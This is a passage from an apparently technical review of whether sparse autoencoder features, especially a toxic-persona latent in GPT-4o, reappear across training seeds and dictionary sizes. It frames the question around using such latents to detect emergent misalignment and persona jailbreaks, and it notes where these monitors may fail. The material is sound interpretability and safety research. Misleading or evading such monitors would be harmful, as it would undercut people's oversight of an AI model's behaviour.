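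### When two runs must nearly agree

A second, more encouraging theorem by Nelson and colleagues shows that if two SAEs never have a reconstruction error above ε, their dictionaries and codes agree to within amounts that shrink to zero with ε. It requires the restricted isometry property (RIP) only for the latents active on at least one of any two activations in the data. For each latent, there must be two observed supports that share only that latent, so no two latents can always fire together. The codes that share a support must also vary in all k dimensions.

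The proof extends the earlier three-plane example. Activations that share a support lie close to a flat k-dimensional patch. If the errors are small, the second SAE must cover the same activations with nearly the same patch. Two patches that share a single latent meet in a line, which gives that latent's direction. When Nelson and colleagues formalised the argument in the proof-checking language Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original assumption about varied codes was too weak. They replaced it, and Lean now confirms the core of the proof.

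How small does ε have to be? Their formula allows at most

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2))

where δ is the RIP constant, α is a number that depends on δ and is at most 1, and ζ measures how varied the codes are. We can work out the most generous case. For activations of length one and k = 40, with δ = 0 and α = 1, ζ cannot be much above 1, so the error must stay below about 0.007. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The ordinary TopK version had a mean squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.41. This is some 60 times the limit, and the theorem requires the limit to hold for almost every activation, not just on average.

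The limit is probably much too strict. In one of the paper's synthetic experiments, the typical error was about 0.03, several times the limit, yet the dictionaries from different runs were almost identical. An SAE whose error exceeds the limit loses the guarantee but may still be stable.

Nelson and colleagues also measured how closely trained SAEs meet the RIP condition. For each activation, they took the 2k latents with the highest encoder scores and computed the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between their directions. These would all equal 1 if the directions were perpendicular. In the TopK SAE for Pythia, their average squared distance from 1 was 0.183. An average this size doesn't rule out the most important failure, which is linear dependence among the directions. One zero eigenvalue out of 80 would make the 80 directions linearly dependent but add only about 0.013 to the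 average.

### How sparse the factors are

TopK limits how many latents an SAE can use, but it cannot make the model's own factors sparse. Several theorems on whether SAEs recover the true factors depend on how rarely those factors are active.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each activation as a sum of independent factors, each of which is absent with probability S. As S approaches 1, the true directions become the only optimal dictionary for an SAE with exactly as many latents as there are factors. This happens because almost every activation that contains any factor then contains just one, so no other factor interferes with it.

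At ordinary sparsity, the factors interfere with each other. In one of their examples, three factors have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the second and third point in opposite directions and partly cancel, leaving 0.2. The SAE therefore returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the strongest factor look weaker than the first and omits the third.

The uniqueness result also assumes that no two directions have a positive cosine similarity. In n dimensions, at most 2n directions can satisfy this, so a model with 4,096 dimensions could have at most 8,192 factors. Researchers who train an SAE with 131,072 latents on such a model presumably expect many more.

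Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the SAE's loss with an approximate one that considers each factor on its own. For M factors, the difference between the two losses is at most

M²C(1 − S)²

where C is the largest squared error that the SAE makes on any input. They assume that 1 − S is at most 1/M, so on average no more than one factor is active at a time. At exactly 1/M the bound equals C and is useless, and it becomes informative only when factors are much rarer still. An SAE for a language model typically activates dozens of latents on every token. If that reflects the number of factors present, the approximation does not apply.

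Even within this simplified setting, the results are mostly negative. Some dictionaries reach zero loss without matching a single true direction. Training can also get stuck at a solution that does not minimize the loss. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular factors, two latents and k = 1. One latent fires on both factors and points halfway between them, while the other never fires. Small changes to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone cannot reduce the loss, although the true pair of directions would reduce it to zero. Training on real activations seems to get stuck in a similar way. On activations from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, restarting latents that had stopped firing led to a lower final loss, so the ordinary run had not reached the best solution.

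SAEs can recover the true directions even when the assumptions of these theorems are far from met. Tang and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark with 1,000 factors in 768 dimensions. About ten factors are active at a time, ten times as many as their assumption allows. A TopK SAE with 16,000 latents matched 84.9% of the true directions with a cosine similarity above 0.95. A ReLU SAE matched none, and the average cosine similarity of its best matches was 0.205.

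*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a recovery result for a less restrictive setting, in which each activation may contain up to s factors, and the total number of factors may be unknown and may exceed the number of dimensions. Under two further conditions, the data determine the smallest set of factors that accounts for them. These conditions require at least as many samples as factors. The 136 billion tokens used to train the GPT-4o dictionary would easily provide enough samples, but a large sample does not show that the other requirements are met. The smallest set is also not necessarily the one an auditor wants, because it would presumably merge factors that always occur together in fixed proportion.

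### Factors that occur together

Two factors can be hard to separate even if they sometimes occur apart. Peng and colleagues describe a problem of this kind, which arises when one factor implies another. Suppose that factor j, "the speaker is a toxic character", occurs only where factor i, "someone is speaking", does. Then for any λ ≥ 0

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the directions of the two factors, and zᵢ and zⱼ are their strengths. Both sides add up to the same activation with the same number of terms, and both latents fire on the same tokens as before. But the toxic latent now has a different direction. If the original directions are perpendicular and λ = 1, the cosine similarity between the old and new toxic directions is only 0.71.

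An L1 penalty would again favour the true directions on the left side, but TopK, which OpenAI used for the GPT-4o dictionary, would not. A persona could plausibly have parents of this kind. A second SAE could therefore contain a toxic persona latent that fires on the same passages as #10 but whose direction matches it poorly. Steering with the two latents might also have different effects, since one would partly suppress the parent.

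The assumption about varied codes is harder to assess. It would fail if an SAE used k latents to describe activations that vary in fewer than k ways. Nelson and colleagues regard this as pathological and give an informal argument, but do not measure how often it happens. It may be more common than they suppose, because TopK activates k latents even on a token whose activation contains very little.

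### Encoders that work in one step

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic than most about TopK SAEs. They argue in *Position* that training pushes such an SAE towards the conditions for a unique dictionary. Their argument depends on the encoder recovering each code from the activation it decodes to. If the encoder recovers every k-sparse code exactly, the dictionary satisfies the spark condition, because two different codes can't decode to the same activation when the encoder returns only one code for each activation.

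The logic is sound, but training does not test this round trip. It starts from activations in the data and trains the SAE to reconstruct them, so most of the possible k-sparse codes never come up. Song and colleagues also rely on Hillar and Sommer's theorem, which requires an enormous number of samples for SAEs of realistic size. Even their small synthetic test, with 16 directions in eight dimensions and k = 3, used too few. It has only 560 supports, but the theorem as they state it requires 3 × 560² = 940,800 samples, about 19 times the 50,000 they used. The TopK SAE nevertheless matched the true dictionary with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary SAE.

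A normal encoder can also fail to complete the round trip. Before applying TopK, it gives each latent i a score, wᵢ · x, where wᵢ is its row of the encoder matrix (the offsets do not matter here). If x is a sum of several directions, each one contributes to the score. To prevent this, wᵢ · dⱼ would have to be zero for every pair of different latents. The m × m matrix of these products would then have rank m, but its rank is at most n because the vectors have n coordinates. With more latents than dimensions, some interference always remains, and TopK removes it only where it is small.

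Suppose toxicity has the direction (1, 0, 0), sarcasm has (0, 1, 0) and a mocking villain has (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). If the activation is (1, 1, 0), the sum of toxicity and sarcasm, an encoder that scores each latent by its overlap with the activation gives toxicity 1, sarcasm 1 and the villain 1.2. If it keeps only the two highest-scoring latents (k = 2), it keeps the villain and drops one of the two correct latents. An encoder could learn weights that avoid this mistake for these three directions, but not for every latent in a dictionary with more than n latents.

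*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls the resulting loss the amortisation gap. "Amortised" means the encoder learns one fast function for all activations instead of solving a separate problem for each. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible and well trained enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

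### Three changes to the SAE

Nelson and colleagues tried to bring SAEs closer to the theory with three changes, which they added one after another. The first, AbsTopK, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and allows them to be negative. Ordinary SAEs often need two latents for opposite directions, and a single AbsTopK latent can do the work of both. The second change adds a penalty for departing from the RIP condition. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that repeats

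z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(x − b))

five times, starting from zero. S is here a learned matrix that lets active latents raise or lower one another's scores, so a later step can correct mistakes like the one with the villain.

They compared SAEs trained with different seeds on synthetic data and on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M. Both types of data had 768 dimensions, and every SAE had 4,096 latents. The true dictionary for the simpler synthetic set consisted of 4,096 random directions. They measured agreement between two dictionaries by pairing the latents one to one and averaging the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. The last column shows roughly how many latents, out of 40, two SAEs both activate on a typical token, calculated from their measure of overlap between codes.

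| SAE | Synthetic error | Synthetic agreement | Pythia error | Pythia agreement | Shared active latents, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 23 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 31 |
| with RIP penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 28 |
| with multistep encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 22 |

On the synthetic data, the full set of changes made the SAE almost perfectly reproducible. Part of the improvement arises because Nelson and colleagues' synthetic codes contain negative values, which a TopK SAE would have needed about twice as many latents to represent. The benefit of the multistep encoder is more convincing. With the AbsTopK dictionary, a slower greedy search found codes that agreed well between runs, while the one-step encoder's codes did not. The dictionary was already good, so the low agreement came from the encoder.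 On a harder synthetic set, whose true directions form clusters, agreement rose from 0.633 to 0.932.

On the language model Pythia, the multistep encoder again had the lowest error, but its dictionaries agreed less between runs than those of the ordinary TopK SAE. The two variants with the lower errors were the two less stable ones, both on Pythia and on DINOv2, a vision model. Greedy search did not help on Pythia either, as its codes agreed less between runs than the encoder's own. This suggests that the dictionaries were poorly conditioned outside the cases the encoder had learned to handle.

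Nelson and colleagues think the main obstacle is optimisation, since the more flexible encoder can represent better codes. They add that 4,096 latents may be too few. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations have no single best sparse decomposition. The synthetic data were built to have one, so a better fit brought the runs closer together. If the real data have several that are about equally good, a better fit may bring each run closer to a different one. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that an SAE can become more accurate without becoming more reproducible.

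A less reproducible SAE does not necessarily detect concepts less well. Nelson and colleagues tested how accurately the four Pythia SAEs identified concepts chosen in advance. All four scored between 0.906 and 0.909, with ordinary TopK scoring highest. A persona latent could therefore be a good detector even if another training run divided the activity differently.

### Concepts with several dimensions

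All these theorems assume that each factor has one direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is false for some concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. For days of the week, years, temperatures, ages and colours, each set of activations formed a smooth curve or surface, called a manifold. The model also uses these shapes, since moving the activation gradually from the centre of "Wednesday" to the centre of "Thursday" smoothly changed the probabilities of its answers.

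Such a concept has no unique set of latents. Suppose, for example, that its activations are spread evenly round a unit circle in a plane, and an SAE covers the circle with four latents at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Every point on the circle is a weighted sum of the two nearest latent directions, so k = 2 is enough for exact reconstruction. Rotating all four latents by any angle keeps the reconstruction exact and just as sparse, so there are infinitely many equally good dictionaries. An L1 penalty does not favour any of them, because the latent activations sum to about 1.27 on average whatever the angle. With more latents, an SAE could instead divide the circle into short arcs and give each its own latent.

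Nelson and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case. Three directions in one plane are always linearly dependent, so the RIP condition fails as soon as neighbouring parts of the circle use different latents. More data, a better encoder or a perfect optimiser would not help. All exact solutions share the same plane.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why SAEs with different seeds disagree. Their experiments test the related question of how SAEs divide up a manifold. They trained five types of SAE on Llama's layer 19, kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance, and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct each manifold. The number was much larger than the manifold's dimension, so the SAEs had not set aside a compact group of latents for each concept. Instead, many partly redundant latents each covered a small region. On the manifold for calendar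 years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. Both kinds are valid, so neither can be called the only year feature.

The similarity of two decoder directions did not reliably indicate whether they belonged to the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping latents by which ones tend to fire together or exclude one another. This method grouped the latents for temperature, those for colour, and those for political bias, which is the closest of their examples to a persona. It is unclear how common such concepts are. Shi and colleagues take the evidence to show that the idea of one direction per feature has limits, but not how often it fails.

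### Whether a persona is such a concept

Activations for different personas plausibly fill a region with several dimensions, because a character combines traits such as hostility, mockery and willingness to break the law, and these may vary in strength partly independently. One SAE might divide this region by trait and another by typical character, and both could reconstruct the activations well. "Toxic persona" would then be a reasonable name for one part of the region, but the boundaries of that part would depend on the training run.

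This is an inference, because Bhalla and colleagues did not test personas. Some of the GPT-4o results fit it. The SAE had three sarcasm latents with similar but not identical directions, steering with latent #10 and with latent #31 produced different kinds of misbehaviour, and no single latent reproduced the behaviour of a fine-tuned model. But several separate factors, each with its own direction, would explain these results equally well. If the traits of the toxic character always rose and fell together, one direction would be enough to represent the character, and that direction could be unique.

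Researchers could test this without knowing GPT-4o's true factors. They could check whether latents #10, #31, #55 and #89 fire together or replace one another as a character gradually changes from menacing to mocking. They could also train SAEs with several seeds and compare both the individual directions of their persona latents and the subspaces those latents span. If the subspaces matched across seeds but the directions did not, the persona information would be a stable part of the model, and latent #10 would be only one of many ways to describe it.

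## Retraining with a different seed

Theory does not settle whether an SAE trained twice on a real language model would find the same latents, but researchers can test this by changing the seed and keeping the model, training data, dictionary size and sparsity level the same. Several groups have run this test on SAE features in general, mostly in small open models. No published study appears to have run it on a persona feature.

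### Matching the latents of two runs

Because the order of the latents is arbitrary, researchers match latents between two dictionaries using the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent with the most similar one in the other dictionary, so several latents can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives each latent a different partner, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Researchers then either count the pairs whose similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7, or average the similarity over all pairs.

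An example with three latents shows how much the choice of score matters. Suppose run B returns three perpendicular directions, which a researcher labels villain, mockery and anger. Run A returns (0.96, 0.28, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) in the same coordinates, and the labels are villain, mocking villain and insults. The cosine similarities are then simply the coordinates:

| | B: villain | B: mockery | B: anger |
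|---|---|---|---|
| A: villain | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 |
| A: mocking villain | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A: insults | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Every latent in run A has a neighbour with a similarity of 0.80 or above, so the nearest-neighbour rule gives three matches out of three. But the villain and the mocking villain share a neighbour, so one-to-one matching pairs the mocking villain with mockery instead, at 0.60, which leaves two matches. The nearest-neighbour rule also gives two if we start from run B, because mockery's nearest neighbour in run A is only at 0.60. The average similarity of the one-to-one pairs is 0.79. Some researchers also require the encoder rows to match. If the rows for the two villains agree but those for insults and anger have a similarity of only 0.5, one match is left. The agreement between the same two dictionaries is therefore 100%, 79%, 67% or 33%, depending on the score.

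The choice between nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs seems to matter least. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules on SAEs for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%. The other choices matter more. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) trained TopK SAEs on the very small model Pythia-70M and scored them in three ways. The average nearest-neighbour similarity was at most 0.32. Fewer than 10% of the latents had a decoder match above 0.7, and fewer than 2% passed a stricter test on both encoder and decoder.

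For a single persona latent, the nearest-neighbour rule takes far less computation than the Hungarian algorithm. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reports in a blog post that the Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory to match two dictionaries of 131,000 latents. Its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size, so at the same speed it would take almost four years to match two dictionaries of 2.1 million latents, the size OpenAI used for GPT-4o. Comparing latent #10 with every direction in a second dictionary of that size would take only 2.1 million dot products.

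### What a match at 0.7 shows

Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, much closer than expected by chance. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7. EleutherAI chose 0.7 as its threshold because it excludes over 99% of the latents for which the encoder and decoder give different partners.

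But 46 degrees is still a wide angle. The two versions of the toxic direction in the earlier example from Peng and colleagues had a similarity of 0.71, so they would count as the same feature in a seed test.

Researchers can therefore also check when the matched latents fire. Lim and colleagues did this for Pythia-70M and found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of matched latents, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so a typical match in their SAEs was not just some nearby direction. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched the latents of SAEs for an image model once by direction and once by the images that activated them. Reassuringly, both ways of matching ranked the training methods in the same order.

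The most demanding test is whether removing either latent in a matched pair has the same effect on the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran this test on the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li subtracted one latent's contribution from every activation at a layer, let the rest of the network run, and recorded how the output changed. Then Li did the same with the latent's partner from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of 2,560 matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and none passed when Li shuffled the partners.

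Most of the outcomes follow from what the two latents add at the layer itself. Li measures the relative difference between their contributions as

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, ρ measures how well their activations agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. A pair should pass if this number is at most 0.25, and the prediction was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first test images. The formula also shows how loose the usual threshold is. The best possible r equals cρ, which reduces the expression to 1 − (cρ)², so cρ has to be at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder similarity of 0.7 can't meet this condition even if they fire on exactly the same tokens. Whether language models behave like these vision models is an open question, but the algebra is the same.

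### Why published figures range from 30% to 82%

The best-known results are in Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026). They trained TopK SAEs on the output of a feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, using the same data in the same order for every run. They then matched features between runs one-to-one, once using the encoder and once using the decoder, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

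Two SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. The feature pairs formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common, so a somewhat different similarity threshold would not change these percentages much. The details of the setup do seem to matter, because an earlier EleutherAI post reported 53% for what appears to be the same Pythia experiment.

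A latent that is missing from one new run could still turn up in the next. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine, and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many runs were added. Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned counterpart in the second run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words.

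Overlap also fell as the dictionary grew. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used the same matching algorithm and threshold on an SAE with only 15 latents, trained on whole sentences from a reasoning model. Across five seeds, 93.3% of the latents matched.

Song and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion from similar experiments. They report a consistency of 0.82 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, and 0.79 for SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Their score is the average similarity of one-to-one decoder pairs, the measure Nelson and colleagues used for their Pythia SAEs, rather than the share of features that match. If 42% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, the average would be 0.66, so the same two dictionaries could look poorly matched by the share of matching features and fairly consistent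 by the average.

The measure does not explain the whole gap. In Song and colleagues' Pythia SAEs, 83% of the pairs had a decoder similarity above 0.58. We don't know how many of these reached 0.7 or would have passed the encoder test, but the share is probably well above 42%. Song and colleagues' dictionary was half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, and it described the residual stream instead of a feedforward block. They also tried several sparsity levels and reported the one with the highest consistency, which is not how other researchers usually choose their settings. The difference in training length should have given Paulo and Belrose the higher overlap, because they trained on 8 billion tokens instead of 500 million and found that longer training increases overlap.

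| Study | Model | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | share matched on encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | share matched on encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | average decoder similarity | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | average decoder similarity | 0.79 |
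| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | share with a decoder match in both other runs | 64% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | share with a decoder match | under 10% |

The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile, since both teams trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of the same model. One dictionary was twice the size of the other, but training length may have mattered more. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion, so a seed-stability figure is hard to interpret without the number of training tokens.

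Song and colleagues also found evidence that similar directions have similar meanings. They had a language model write explanations for matched latents and rate the similarity of each pair of explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, while pairs below 0.12 scored 1.7. Latents that fired more often were more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the 33 most frequent and 0.51 for the 127 rarest. Paulo and Belrose saw the same tendency at the extremes, although some of their unmatched latents fired quite often.

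In a synthetic test with 80 true directions, Song and colleagues gave the SAE 160 latents. The best 80 latents matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.95, but two full dictionaries from different runs matched each other at only 0.77. The first score excludes the 80 spare latents, while the second includes them. Two dictionaries can therefore have low agreement even if both found every true direction.

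Agreement between SAEs can also be misleadingly high when they start from the same seed. Researchers often use Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, because training their own is expensive. The DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably contributed to an earlier finding that features match well between neighbouring layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent success of a method for making SAEs more stable to shared starting weights. Finding a persona latent in two Gemma Scope dictionaries therefore doesn't show that it would reappear with a different seed.

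### Reappearance rates in 96 runs

A single comparison between two runs says little about any particular latent. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They took one SAE as the anchor and looked for a nearest neighbour at 0.7 or above in each of the other 95. A latent's reappearance rate is the share of those runs that contain a match:

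p̂ = (number of runs with a match) / 95

They call a latent stable if the rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The average rate was about 0.75. Latents tended towards the extremes, with a large group returning almost every time and a smaller one almost never. In their comparison of SAE types, 52% of the latents in this setup were stable and 10% unstable. At the same dictionary size, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B to 22% in an early layer of GPT-2.

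Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model explain each latent from the texts that activated it. Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro" or "wr", while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and topics. One stable latent responded to phrases that describe characters in stories or films. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

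The researchers then tested how much each group contributes by masking latents, or setting them to zero and rebuilding the activation from the rest. Unstable latents fire less than half as often as stable ones, so they masked four unstable latents for every stable one. Masking the unstable latents hardly changed the reconstruction, and feeding the result back into GPT-2 made its next-token predictions only slightly worse. Masking the smaller set of stable latents did much more damage. But the test measures average effects over ordinary text. A latent that matters only in rare situations, as one for a toxic persona might, could have a negligible effect here and still be important for safety.

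As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. The main GPT-2 runs used 61,000 tokens per latent, and the longest run used 610,000. OpenAI used 136 billion tokens to train 2.1 million latents for GPT-4o, or about 65,000 tokens per latent. If stability depends on tokens per latent, which nobody has shown, the GPT-4o dictionary may not have reached its own plateau.

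### Stable subspaces with unstable directions

When a latent has no match after retraining with a different seed, the new SAE may not capture the activity that latent described, or it may cover the same region of activation space with other directions. To distinguish these cases, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the space spanned by all the unstable latents of one run with the corresponding space in other runs.

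They measured how much of the activation space the latents' directions occupy by effective rank, which counts dimensions but gives less weight to those the directions barely use. In equally large samples, unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500 and stable latents about 620, out of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations. The unstable latents are therefore concentrated in a smaller part of the space. That part was similar in every run, since the main axes of one run's unstable latents accounted for another run's unstable latents almost as well as for their own.

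The researchers conclude that changing the seed often changes how an SAE divides a region, while the region itself stays the same. This matches the circle example from the previous section, where four latents could rotate freely within their plane. But a shared space of 450 dimensions out of 768 is too large to show that a handful of related latents, such as the toxic and sarcastic ones in GPT-4o, would span the same small subspace in every run.

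A synthetic model shows more clearly how a subspace can be reproducible when the individual directions in it are not. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had separate directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features of equal strength. They trained TopK SAEs on these activations with different seeds. The 80 separate features reappeared in almost every run, and the learned versions closely matched the true ones. Latents in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, and most matched no true feature well, but the subspace they spanned was clearly more similar between runs than expected by chance.

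Unlike the circle, the synthetic plane does contain true features, but the SAEs failed to separate them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered these features by selecting activations in which only one unstable latent was active, adding that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error, and sorting the resulting vectors into 20 clusters. The cluster centres lay much closer to the true features than the original latents did. The method requires the number of hidden features, which nobody knows for a language model. Still, the result shows that a direction can fail every seed test even when the activations contain a definite feature that a better method might find.

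The researchers do not claim that all instability arises this way. Lim and colleagues also worry that stable latents might be matched only by chance where many directions crowd into a shared region. They found little sign of this. In the most crowded parts of the dictionary, matched latents fired together even more consistently than elsewhere.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a team retrains an SAE five times and finds a match for its persona latent every time. If the true reappearance rate is p and the seeds are independent, the probability of n matches in n runs is pⁿ. The lowest rate that is still compatible with the result at the 95% level is the one for which this probability equals 0.05:

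p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Matches | Lower bound on the reappearance rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.22 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |

Five matches out of five are therefore compatible with a latent that an SAE finds only 55% of the time. Showing that a latent is stable in the sense of Gerasimov and colleagues would take 59 new runs with no misses, or 93 with one. For an SAE like the one for GPT-4o, 59 runs would process about 8 trillion tokens. The bound also assumes that the team chose the latent before testing it. If the team tested all ten of the strongest misalignment latents and reported the one that matched in all five runs, the bound would fall from 55% to 35%.

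A few runs are more informative if we know how stable latents usually are. Suppose, roughly as in GPT-2, that 52% of latents are stable and match 98% of the time, 10% almost never match, and the match rates of the rest are spread evenly in between. Five matches in five runs then raise the probability that a latent is stable from 52% to about 90%. This estimate depends on the assumption that the persona latent is a random draw from a dictionary like GPT-2's.

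Lim and colleagues tried to identify stable latents without retraining. They measured six properties of each latent in a single run, including how often it fires and how close its direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A simple classifier used these properties to separate stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. Closeness to other latents was the best single predictor. They were surprised to find that latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones.

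The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it reached 0.77 after the researchers rescaled the measurements for that model, but it did worse than chance without the rescaling. OpenAI could calculate the same six properties for latent #10 from the dictionary it already has. The result would be a rough estimate, since nobody has fitted such a classifier to SAEs anywhere near the size of OpenAI's.

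Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all measured these rates by changing only the starting weights and keeping the training data in the same order. Lim and colleagues suspect that the fixed order makes latents easier to match, so the rates could be lower if the order also changed between runs.

### What this predicts for persona features

Some persona studies mention several seeds, but these, like the three that Wang and colleagues used, are for the fine-tuning and not the SAE. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), which trains image-and-text models to be more cautious, cites earlier work in which ten misalignment features of a Llama model appeared in all three fine-tuning runs. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* uses existing open-source SAEs and a single seed for all its experiments. These studies support the claim that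 fine-tuning strengthens the same latents each time, provided the dictionary already contains them.

The general results give some reason to expect latent #10 to reappear with a different seed. It responds to the character of a whole passage, and in GPT-2, latents that depend on broad context are more often stable than those that depend on spelling. An explanation such as "toxic speech by a morally questionable character" also resembles those GPT-5 learned to associate with stable latents. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that broad groups of related features may be more consistent across seeds than individual features, which would make it more likely that every run finds some latents for toxic or sarcastic speech.

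The size of GPT-4o's SAE is a reason to doubt that retraining with a different seed would find the same latents. It has 2.1 million latents, 16 times as many as the Llama SAEs, where Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of latents were shared across seeds. No published seed test has used an SAE close to that size. Only 64 latents are active on each token, so the average latent fires on about 30 tokens in a million. In Song and colleagues' Pythia SAE, latents that fired between 2 and 54 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.74 across seeds, somewhat below the overall 0.82. But that result may not carry over to GPT-4o's SAE, which is 128 times larger, because a firing rate that was unusually low in the Pythia SAE would be typical there. OpenAI has not published how often latent #10 fires on ordinary text.

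None of these patterns gives an auditor a reliable reappearance rate for latent #10 or predicts what a new run would contain in its place. The new SAE might have a single toxic latent at a slightly different angle, or several that divide the old one's role, some firing on menace and others on mockery. It might also have a latent with nearly the same direction that fires on different passages. To work as an alarm, a new latent would need more than a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the old one. It would also have to separate persona jailbreaks from other jailbreaks, and its activation would have to rise in the fine-tuned models before the misalignment score does.

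## Changing the dictionary size

Researchers choose the number of latents before training, and it affects both how well dictionaries match between seeds and what the latents stand for. Several narrower latents in a large dictionary often replace one latent in a small dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example in which a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, and a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Nearly all the evidence on dictionary size concerns general features like these, so applying it to personas is an inference.

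### A parent concept and its children

Suppose a model represents sarcasm along a direction s. Sarcastic advice also has its own direction, a, and sarcastic fiction has its own direction, f. The three directions are perpendicular unit vectors. In the training text, 2% of tokens are sarcastic advice, with the activation s + a, and 2% are sarcastic fiction, with s + f. Another 1% are sarcastic in some other way and have the activation s. All other tokens have an activation of zero. Sarcasm is the parent concept and the two varieties are its children, because neither occurs without it.

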